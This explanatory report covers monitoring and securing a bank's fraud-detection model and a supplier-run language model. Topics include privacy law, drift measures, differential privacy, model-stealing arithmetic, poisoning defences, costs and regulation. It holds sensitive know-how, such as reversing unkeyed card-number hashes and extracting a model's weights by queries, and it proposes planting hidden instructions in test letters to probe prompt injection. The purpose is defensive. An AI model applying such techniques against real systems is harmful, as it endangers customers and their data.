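The bank may want to know whether its model refuses legitimate purchases by members of an ethnic minority more often than those by other customers. This can happen even if the model isn't given ethnicity, because neighbourhood and shopping habits can correlate with it. To measure the difference, the bank needs to know the ethnicity of at least some cardholders. The GDPR treats ethnicity, like religion and health, as a "special category" of data and prohibits its use unless an exception applies.

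Before July 2026, the AI Act's exception for bias checks covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The bank can now use it for the fraud model, but only where strictly necessary to find or correct biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The law creates no new duty to look for bias in these additional cases.

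The conditions are strict. The bank must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must record why it needed the sensitive data, pseudonymise them, restrict and document access, and give no other party access. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

These rules suit a one-off audit better than continuous monitoring. If the bank corrects a bias in March and deletes the data, and customers' habits then change, it would have to collect the data again to check whether the bias had returned. An outside monitoring service could not receive the data. Article 4a also doesn't cover ordinary drift checks, so the bank couldn't use it to collect health data just because it might improve a drift monitor.

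### Counts, pseudonyms and closed environments

Many drift measures need only counts. For 200 features with ten bins each, the bank could save 2,000 counts a day, discard the million records behind them, and still calculate exactly the same daily PSI.

The drawback is that the bank can't use the counts to answer new questions later. If it counted amounts and hours separately, it can't find out afterwards whether large purchases moved from day to night. It could count every pair of features jointly, but 200 features make 19,900 pairs, and with 100 cells each that is 1.99 million cells, about twice the number of payments that day. Many cells would then contain a single payment, and the counts would no longer protect anyone's privacy. Rao and colleagues quote the term "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" for this difficulty.

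A pseudonymised log keeps the individual records but replaces the card number with a code. An ordinary hash of the number is a poor code. The first eight of 16 digits often identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves seven unknown digits, or ten million possibilities. A laptop can hash them all in seconds and find the match. The bank should use a hash that also depends on a secret key and store the key separately from the log.

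The remaining fields can still identify people. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye et al., 2015) examined three months of card records from 1.1 million people and found that four purchases, each with its shop and day, were enough to single out 90% of them. The bank must therefore treat the log as personal data and limit how long it keeps it. Ninety days would cover the chargebacks, but the bank would have to hold 90 million records and still could not compare this December with the last. Keeping the records for 90 days and the counts for several years would solve most of this problem.

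The bank can also run the monitor where the data already are and export only alarms and totals. Rao and colleagues note that some monitoring tools are designed around this arrangement. It works until an alarm goes off and someone has to read individual cases. An emergency procedure helps by giving a named engineer access for a few hours and logging what the engineer opens, but it is harder to give outside specialists access.

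### How noise hides a small shift

If the bank wants to send its counts to a supplier or share them with other banks, it can add random noise to them. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues set out the usual standard, differential privacy, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Take any two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A program M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

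P(M(with the person) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(without the person) in S)

and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. At ε = 0.1, one person's presence makes no result more than about 1.11 times as likely. For counts, it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale m/ε, where m is the most payments that one person can contribute. The noise then has a standard deviation of √2 · m/ε.

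The gift-card wave adds 380 purchases to a daily count of 20,000, which has a standard deviation of 141 by chance alone. Suppose the bank counts at most 20 payments per cardholder a day and chooses ε = 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of 283, and together with chance this makes

√(141² + 283²) ≈ 316

The rise is 2.7 standard deviations without the noise and 1.2 with it. If the alarm goes off falsely on 5% of days, the noise lowers the bank's chance of noticing the change on a given day from 85% to 31%. The bank could raise that chance to about 97% by averaging nine days of counts, so the noise delays detection by roughly a week.

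The same noise would blur a much clearer signal, the rise in confirmed gift-card frauds. The rise is obvious in the exact figures, but at 380 a day it is only 1.3 times the standard deviation of the noise. Here the bank can limit the count to one fraud per cardholder a day, which reduces the standard deviation to 14 and makes the rise obvious again.

Privacy losses also add up, which is a harder problem. If the bank publishes counts for 200 features and divides ε = 0.1 equally among them, each count gets 200 times as much noise. With the limit of 20 payments, the noise has a standard deviation of about 57,000, nearly three times the number of gift-card purchases. Publishing every day for a year raises the total ε for a regular customer to 36.5, at which the guarantee offers almost no protection. More careful accounting reduces these figures, but the bank would still have to publish counts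 for fewer features or publish less often.

Privacy noise distorts drift scores more at small firms, which have fewer records. Suppose a lender sorts 200 applications a day into four bins and adds noise that protects each application at ε = 0.1. On a day when nothing had changed, noise and chance would give a PSI of about 0.1, as large as the real shift in the earlier purchase-amount example. For monitoring within one company, exact counts with restricted access are usually the better choice.

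### The log as a target

Logs kept for monitoring can create a privacy risk. In *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information* (2025), the security firm Wiz reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys.

The bank's log of dispute letters would be sensitive too. A customer may explain that she did not notice a fraudulent payment because she was in hospital, which gives the bank health data it never asked for. Software that masks names and account numbers would not remove that explanation. Rao and colleagues cite research on chatbot conversations in which such software mostly missed the sensitive content of sexually explicit stories. Prasad notes that harmless-looking data can become sensitive when combined.

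A stolen log of the fraud model's scores would also help criminals attack the model. Each entry pairs a payment's inputs with its score, which is what an attacker needs to train a substitute model. One day's log holds a million such examples, and an attacker who had it could avoid any limit on queries to the model. The bank therefore has a security reason as well as a legal one to delete scores when it no longer needs them.

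### Zero-retention contracts

Suppliers of language models have commonly kept customers' prompts and answers for a limited time, often 30 days, to look for misuse. Some offer a zero-retention contract, under which they store neither after sending the answer. The supplier then has no copy of the dispute letters for thieves to steal or courts to demand. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements.

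Because the supplier doesn't keep prompts, it has none to examine if the bank reports in April that a summary in March was wrong. It may be unable to tell whether a fault in its servers or a misleading letter caused the error. It is also less likely to notice when many customers receive letters with the same hidden instructions. The supplier can still run its own test prompts and monitor statistics that contain no text.

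If the supplier retains no data, the bank can still keep its own log, and has more need of one. The letter is already in the bank's case file, but the bank would also need to record the full prompt, the answer, the time and the model version to reconstruct what happened. A company that signs a zero-retention contract and turns off its own logging, believing that both steps protect customers, can't investigate a bad answer. Sharing the log with the supplier may also cause problems, because, as Rao and colleagues note, activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not lawfully share without consent.

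### Where privacy and robustness meet

Limits on what a model reveals serve privacy and security at once. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) how much exact scores can give away. Suppose the bank's model were a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, with 200 numerical inputs. Then

ln(f(x) / (1 − f(x))) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀₀x₂₀₀ + b

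and each query gives an attacker one linear equation in 201 unknowns. With 201 suitable queries, he can solve for all of them. The exact copy that is out of reach for models in general is possible here.

A limit of 100 queries a day would delay the attacker only until the third day. If the model returned only "approved" or "refused", the attacker would need many more queries, and the limit would become a serious obstacle. Both measures also hinder membership inference, which works best with exact scores.

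Training a model with differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect it. This protects the people in the data and weakens an attacker who can plant only a few poisoned examples. The protection against poisoning fades as the attacker plants more examples, so it would do little against a fraud ring with 2,000 purchases. Differential privacy also tends to reduce accuracy, especially on rare cases.

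Defences against adversarial attacks can also weaken privacy. Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal found in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that defences such as adversarial training could make membership inference easier. These defences make a model's predictions stable around each training example, which strengthens that example's influence on the model. A bank that hardened its fraud model this way would have another reason to hide the scores.

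## What retrofitting an existing system involves

Suppose the bank has settled its retention periods with the privacy team and now wants to start monitoring its fraud model. The table divides the job into eight steps, with an assumed number of working days for each. The total is 60 days for one model at a bank that keeps its payments in one database.

| Step | What the bank reuses | What it adds | Who does the work | Days |
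|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the models in use | List of servers and software, purchasing records | An entry and an owner for each model | IT risk staff, department heads | 5 |
| Record each prediction | Payment program, database | Inputs, score, decision and model version | Software engineer | 10 |
| Fix a reference period | Data warehouse | Saved counts for each feature | Data scientist | 3 |
| Join the labels | Disputes system, ledger | A daily matching program, calls to customers | Data engineer, fraud team | 15 |
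| Set thresholds | Past payments | A limit for each chart | Data scientist, fraud manager | 5 |
| Send alerts | SIEM, ticketing system | Rules, and a queue for the model's owner | Security engineer | 5 |
| Write the response | Incident plan, release system | A fallback rule, a stored earlier model, a check on retraining | Model owner, security team | 7 |
| Test against attacks | Release system | A program that attacks each new version | Data scientist, security tester | 10 |

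Every step starts from something the bank already has. A company without a release system or a usable list of its servers would have to build those first. NIST's draft overlay also assumes that such basics are in place.

### Finding the models and logging their predictions

An IT department usually knows which servers and licences it has, but it can overlook a model that is a single file inside a payment program or that arrived in an update to purchased software. Asking each department which decisions its software makes or suggests will probably find more models than searching the servers.

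The Reserve Bank of India's committee recommends that lenders keep an inventory of their models and update it at least every six months. The inventory would list each model's uses, outside suppliers and data sources, along with customers' complaints about it. This would have given the managers in Cleary's example a reason to connect the complaints to the model.

The bank's model has 200 inputs, which take up 1.6 KB at eight bytes each. The identifier, time, score, decision and version bring each record to about 2 KB. A million predictions a day would average 12 records a second and take up 2 GB a day, or about 730 GB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Logging need not delay any payment if the payment program responds first and writes the record afterwards.

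The program should identify the model version by a hash of the model file, because engineers who enter version numbers by hand will eventually forget one. It should also record which server handled each request. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 sent requests to the wrong servers, so engineers could not have detected it from a log of model versions alone.

Some models' inputs take far more space to store. A camera that sends a pedestrian detector 25 images a second, at 1 MB each, produces about 2.2 TB a day. The operator would have to keep the detector's outputs and only a sample of the images.

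### The reference period and the labels

The bank could use its first month of logged payments as the reference. But if that month already contained a wave of fraud, the monitor would treat the wave as normal. The bank should check the model's predictions against labels once before it sets the reference, in case the model is already inaccurate, as the Michigan sepsis model was. It will also need more than one reference period, because payments in the week before Christmas don't resemble those in February.

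The wait for labels determines how long the retrofit takes. If logging starts on 1 January, the bank won't have all of January's chargebacks until mid-March, however fast its engineers work.

It can start with older data, though, because the ledger and the disputes files already hold years of approved payments and their chargebacks. A data engineer could use them to chart past missed fraud by type of purchase within a few weeks, without needing scores or changing the payment program. A bank that could take only one of the eight steps should probably choose this one, because the chart would reveal the gift-card fraud as soon as the chargebacks arrived.

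Matching labels to payments takes more engineering time than any other step in the table. The payment and disputes systems may identify the same payment differently, and some chargebacks are disputes with the shop over goods that never arrived, which don't indicate a model error.

### Thresholds and alerts

The bank can base its thresholds on the number of alerts that staff have time to investigate. Suppose it charts 200 features and 50 types of purchase every day, and its team can investigate five false alarms a week. That makes 1,750 checks a week, so no more than 0.29% of them can raise a false alarm. If the figures followed a normal distribution, the limit would be about three standard deviations from the mean. Real figures also vary with paydays and holidays, so the data scientist should replay last year's data, count the alarms and adjust the limits.

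Many SIEM suppliers charge by the volume of data they receive. At an assumed €4 per gigabyte, sending every full record would cost about €2,900 a year. The rule for catching the thief needs only the score, shop, time and a code for the card. Sending just these fields, perhaps 100 bytes per record, would reduce the cost to about €150 a year. Drift alerts add a few messages a week, and the SIEM can pass them to the ticketing system, where each gets an owner and a deadline.

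### Deciding in advance how to respond

Staff need to know beforehand what they may do about an alert. If a software update has blanked out a field, the bank can switch the model off and use fixed rules until engineers repair the feed. If a new version of the model is at fault, the release system can restore the previous one within minutes.

Restoring the previous version would not help against the gift-card fraud, because the older model is no better at detecting it. A temporary rule, such as requiring a confirmation code for every gift card, would work faster than retraining but would inconvenience about 20,000 honest buyers a day. Meanwhile, the bank can retrain the model on payments with reliable labels and test it on its set of verified old payments before release.

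The Reserve Bank of India's committee proposes that a failing model should be able to mark itself "unavailable" and trigger the backup. Software can do this when inputs are missing, but during pure concept drift, a person or the label monitor would have to take the model out of service. The committee also recommends drills that simulate data drift and concept drift. The bank could replay the gift-card wave on a test copy of its systems and time how long staff take to introduce the temporary rule.

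To detect silent decline, the committee suggests that people periodically check a sample of decisions, for example 1%. At the bank, 1% is 10,000 payments a day, which would occupy 104 full-time staff at five minutes per payment. A sample's precision depends on how many cases it contains and hardly at all on their share of the total. About 820 randomly chosen cases a month would be enough to notice a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%. At a 1% rate, a lender that makes 50 decisions a day would check only one every two days and take four and a half years to reach 820.

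### Attacking each new version

Before each release, the bank can run a program that imitates a thief. The program takes 1,000 fraudulent payments that the model rejects and tries up to ten variations of each, changing only what a thief controls, such as the amount, the shop and the time. At 40 milliseconds per variation, the test takes less than seven minutes. If the new version approves many more of these payments than the old one did, the release system holds it back until somebody finds out why.

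This kind of automatic test finds only the tricks its author thought of. The Reserve Bank of India's committee therefore also recommends red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It recommends this before every major update, whenever the conditions of use change, and at least every six months for medium-risk and high-risk uses. Its indicative list classes fraud detection as medium-risk.

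### What monitoring the fraud model might cost

The next table assumes that an hour of staff time costs €50.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 730 GB at €0.02 per GB per month | €175 |
| Setting up | 60 working days, in the first year only | €24,000 |
| Handling alerts | Five a week, two hours each | €26,000 |
| Random sample of labels | 820 cases a month, five minutes each | €41,000 |
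| Calls to gift-card buyers | 200 a day, five minutes each | €304,000 |

Labelling 820 cases takes about 68 hours and costs €3,400, nearly twenty times as much as storing a year of records. The daily calls cost more than everything else combined, but they might still be worth it. If each fraudulent gift-card purchase costs the bank €50, discovering the wave after one day instead of six weeks saves about €780,000. The calls would pay for themselves if such a wave came once every two and a half years, provided the bank had guessed the right type of purchase to check.

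Companies rarely publish what a retrofit cost them. The overhead of Gmail's scrambling step is one of the few that have been measured, and it is negligible. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet all its duties under the AI Act. It expected the user to spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These forecasts look low for a system that needs regular labelling by hand.

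### The SecMLOps framework and its test

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger programme than the bank's eight steps. MLOps is the practice of automating how a company trains, releases and monitors its models. The SecMLOps framework adds security tasks at every stage and divides the work among eight roles, from the business manager who sets the policy to a "SecMLOps engineer" who runs security tests and leads incident response.

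Much of the technology is general-purpose. Of the 15 example products that Zhang and colleagues list, 13 handle common IT tasks such as managing encryption keys, releasing software and collecting logs, and two are specific to machine learning.

The procedures are probably stricter than most companies' own. In the worked example, a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars, the data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer must both approve each new version, which carries a signed record of its training data and settings. If someone compromises the model, the team restores the last verified version or switches to a "safe mode" model that puts security ahead of performance.

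To detect poisoning, the policy also requires a "golden dataset" of verified clean examples equal to at least 10% of the training data. If the bank trained on 60 million payments, it would need six million verified ones. Checking them by hand at five minutes each would take 500,000 hours. The bank would therefore have to accept the absence of a chargeback as proof for nearly all of them, and a fraud ring's fully paid purchases would pass that check.

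Zhang and colleagues tested defences on an existing detector, using 2,975 training images and 500 test images from German cities. They combined adversarial training with three other techniques: mixing patches of different training images, stopping training early, and transferring what one model has learned to another. The table gives the average percentage of pedestrians the detector missed, counting only those reasonably large and visible in the image.

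| Condition | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning, with a 10% chance of altering each training label | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM, which alters the image in one step | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the smallest effective change | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences raise the miss rate by 1.5 percentage points when there is no attack, but they prevent most of the additional misses an attack would cause. The increase is larger in other settings. In a separate comparison, the miss rate rose from 11.3% without defences to 23.7% with strong adversarial training, which also needed 450 passes through the training data instead of 290.

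The policy's pass mark is lenient. A model must keep at least 80% of its normal performance under attacks of a set strength. If performance means the share of pedestrians detected, a detector that normally finds 90% of them could pass while finding 72% under attack.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the average time per image rose from 39 to 47 milliseconds, and that security monitoring took 2.3 GB of additional memory and 12 to 15% more processor time. The slower responses may come from their checks on incoming images, which take five to eight milliseconds. They attribute the slowdown to adversarial training, but that training changes a model's parameters without changing the number of calculations it performs.

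Whether the extra eight milliseconds matter depends on the use. A cardholder would not notice them, but a car that takes 25 images a second has only 40 milliseconds to process each one, so the protected detector would fall behind on the hardware used in the test.

The experiment compares a combination of training methods with some of its parts, and early stopping with adversarial training sometimes did as well as the full combination or better. It does not test the framework's roles, approvals or incident plans, so a company can't tell from it whether hiring a SecMLOps engineer would prevent any failures. Zhang and colleagues admit that small teams may have to merge roles, which weakens the separation of duties, and that firms without established procedures may find the whole programme overwhelming.

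### How little of the research comes from working systems

Practical tests are often lacking. Of the 136 studies that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, about 13% included an evaluation in industry. Just over half relied on laboratory experiments, simulations or similar methods, and nearly a quarter proposed a solution with no evaluation beyond a small example.

Cost is even less studied. Only one study in the review's tables reports any business measures, including maintenance cost and return on investment. It is also the only one that tracks how often a company has to roll back a model.

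Naveed and colleagues also report that people still do much of the work by hand. Some methods require engineers to choose the thresholds, and others need experts to label data. According to research they cite, practitioners typically decide what to monitor based on past incidents, intuition, or trial and error. A bank that relied on past incidents, for example, would probably start monitoring gift cards only after its first wave of gift-card fraud.

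Nearly half of the studies use methods that need no labels once the model is in service. These methods are easier to install, but for the reason given earlier they cannot detect pure concept drift.

The review gives some support for extending existing systems. The studies most often mention the open-source tools Grafana, Prometheus, Evidently and MLflow. Grafana and Prometheus are general tools that many IT departments already use to chart server health. Products made for machine learning often lack that kind of monitoring, so companies combine the two. Naveed and colleagues recommend that researchers write more extensions for existing tools instead of building new tools.

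### Old systems that cannot log

A bank's twenty-year-old payment system may return only "approved" or "refused" and discard the score. If the bank can't safely change the system, it can record the messages that enter and leave it, which contain the inputs and the decision. It can look up the version in its record of software changes. If the bank still has the model file, it can also run a copy on a newer server. Once it has checked that the copy reaches the same decisions as the original, it can feed the copy the same inputs and log its scores.

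Sometimes neither is possible, for instance because the old program calculates half of the inputs internally. The bank then has only its ledger and chargebacks to work with, as it did under the strict privacy settings.

Old hardware may have room for records of only one payment in a hundred, or 10,000 a day. A random sample of that size is large enough to detect data drift. With ten bins, chance alone would give an average PSI of about 0.0009. But the sample would contain only about four of the day's 400 fraudulent gift-card purchases, so the bank should keep every record that later receives a chargeback. Zhang and colleagues expect that small devices may also lack the memory for detailed logs, and advise their operators to keep the most critical controls and accept less monitoring.

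### Models inside purchased software

A personnel department may acquire a model as part of a larger software package, and its staff may see a ranking of applicants without the scores behind it. They can still compare the ranking with later outcomes, as bank supervisors recommended in 2011 for purchased models. But if the rankings are less accurate one month, staff can't tell whether the cause was a change in the applicants or a new version of the model.

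The customer can fix much of this in the contract. The customer should ask for the score and model version with every answer, notice before the supplier changes the model, and a way to export the records. The customer also needs written permission for attack tests, because a licence that forbids reverse engineering might be read as forbidding anyone to send the model thousands of altered inputs. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a small lender often can't and may have to choose its supplier based on what the standard contract already includes.

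### Language models run by a supplier

To test the model that summarises dispute letters, the bank can write 820 fictional letters and list the facts that each summary must contain, such as the amount, the date, and whether the customer denies making the purchase. At ten minutes per letter, this takes about 137 hours. Because the letters are fictional, the privacy team has no reason to object. Some letters should contain hidden instructions so that the test also covers prompt injection.

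A program can send the letters every day and check the summaries for the listed facts. Suppliers charge by the token, which is a piece of a word. If each letter and its summary together use 3,000 tokens, the test uses about 2.5 million tokens a day. At an assumed €3 per million tokens, it costs about €2,700 a year. Having people read real summaries costs much more, although staff must still read some.

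The bank should also pin the version by naming an exact version in each request. When the supplier retires that version, the bank needs time to check the replacement. Anthropic has promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice for its public models. Reading 820 real summaries from the new version would take one person about three and a half weeks, so 60 days is enough if the bank can spare that person.

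Service contracts usually guarantee that a model will be available but seldom that its answers will be right, so they leave the same gap as ordinary service monitoring. The bank could ask the supplier to report known quality faults, including those caused by changes to its servers, and to help investigate bad answers.

Evidence on monitoring these models is limited. Naveed and colleagues left language models out of their review and noted that the available tools did not fully meet practitioners' needs.

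### What the vendors had to buy

Large security companies have acquired many of their defences for AI by buying other companies. Cisco agreed to buy Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point made a deal for Lakera, F5 for CalypsoAI and SentinelOne for Prompt Security. The buyers already sold firewalls or other security software, so the purchases suggest that their own products lacked adequate tests and filters for models. The purchases are weaker evidence that the acquired products work, because some buyers may have acted out of fear of missing a fashionable market.

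Most of these purchases concerned language models and their prompts, so they point to a gap in defences against attacks more than in drift monitoring. Cloud providers built drift monitoring themselves. Naveed and colleagues list Amazon SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI among the platforms that monitor both data and model behaviour. The data company Snowflake instead bought the model-monitoring firm TruEra in 2024. A company that already rents one of these platforms may have drift monitoring available but not switched on.

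### The legal minimum

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime. It also requires measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, where appropriate. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform once in use. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and user, so it would have to do this monitoring itself. The fraud model is probably exempt from both articles.

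The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed these duties and the logging duties, so they will apply to credit models from December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Until those standards are published, a company that retrofits a credit model has to judge for itself how robust the model must be.

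Article 72's start date is less clear than Article 15's. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new timetable as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 15 is in that chapter, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading Article 72 may have applied since August 2026. In practice it can hardly apply before the rules that define a high-risk system, which are postponed. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, seems to read the change this way too, since its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* describes the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed to 2027 or 2028.

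A retrofit that counts as a substantial modification could bring an older system under the rules. Adding a log to an old credit model probably would not count, but replacing the model might.

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before use and monitor them afterwards, including for changes in the data or the setting. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply and had to stop using systems that did not, unless an official granted a waiver. The memorandum does not bind private banks. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, affects suppliers more directly because it directs agencies to seek notice before a supplier adds new AI features.

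A Reserve Bank of India committee recommends that lenders validate and monitor their models, with mechanisms to detect and correct drift (recommendation 16 of 26). Recommendation 19 covers security, 20 covers red teaming, and 21 covers fallback plans and drills. The committee often writes that lenders "must" do these things, but its report alone does not make them binding.

The committee also proposes an incentive for lenders to report incidents, carry out audits and test their systems against attack. If a lender had done all three, supervisors would normally let it correct a first failure before taking full action. The lender would still have to compensate its customers.
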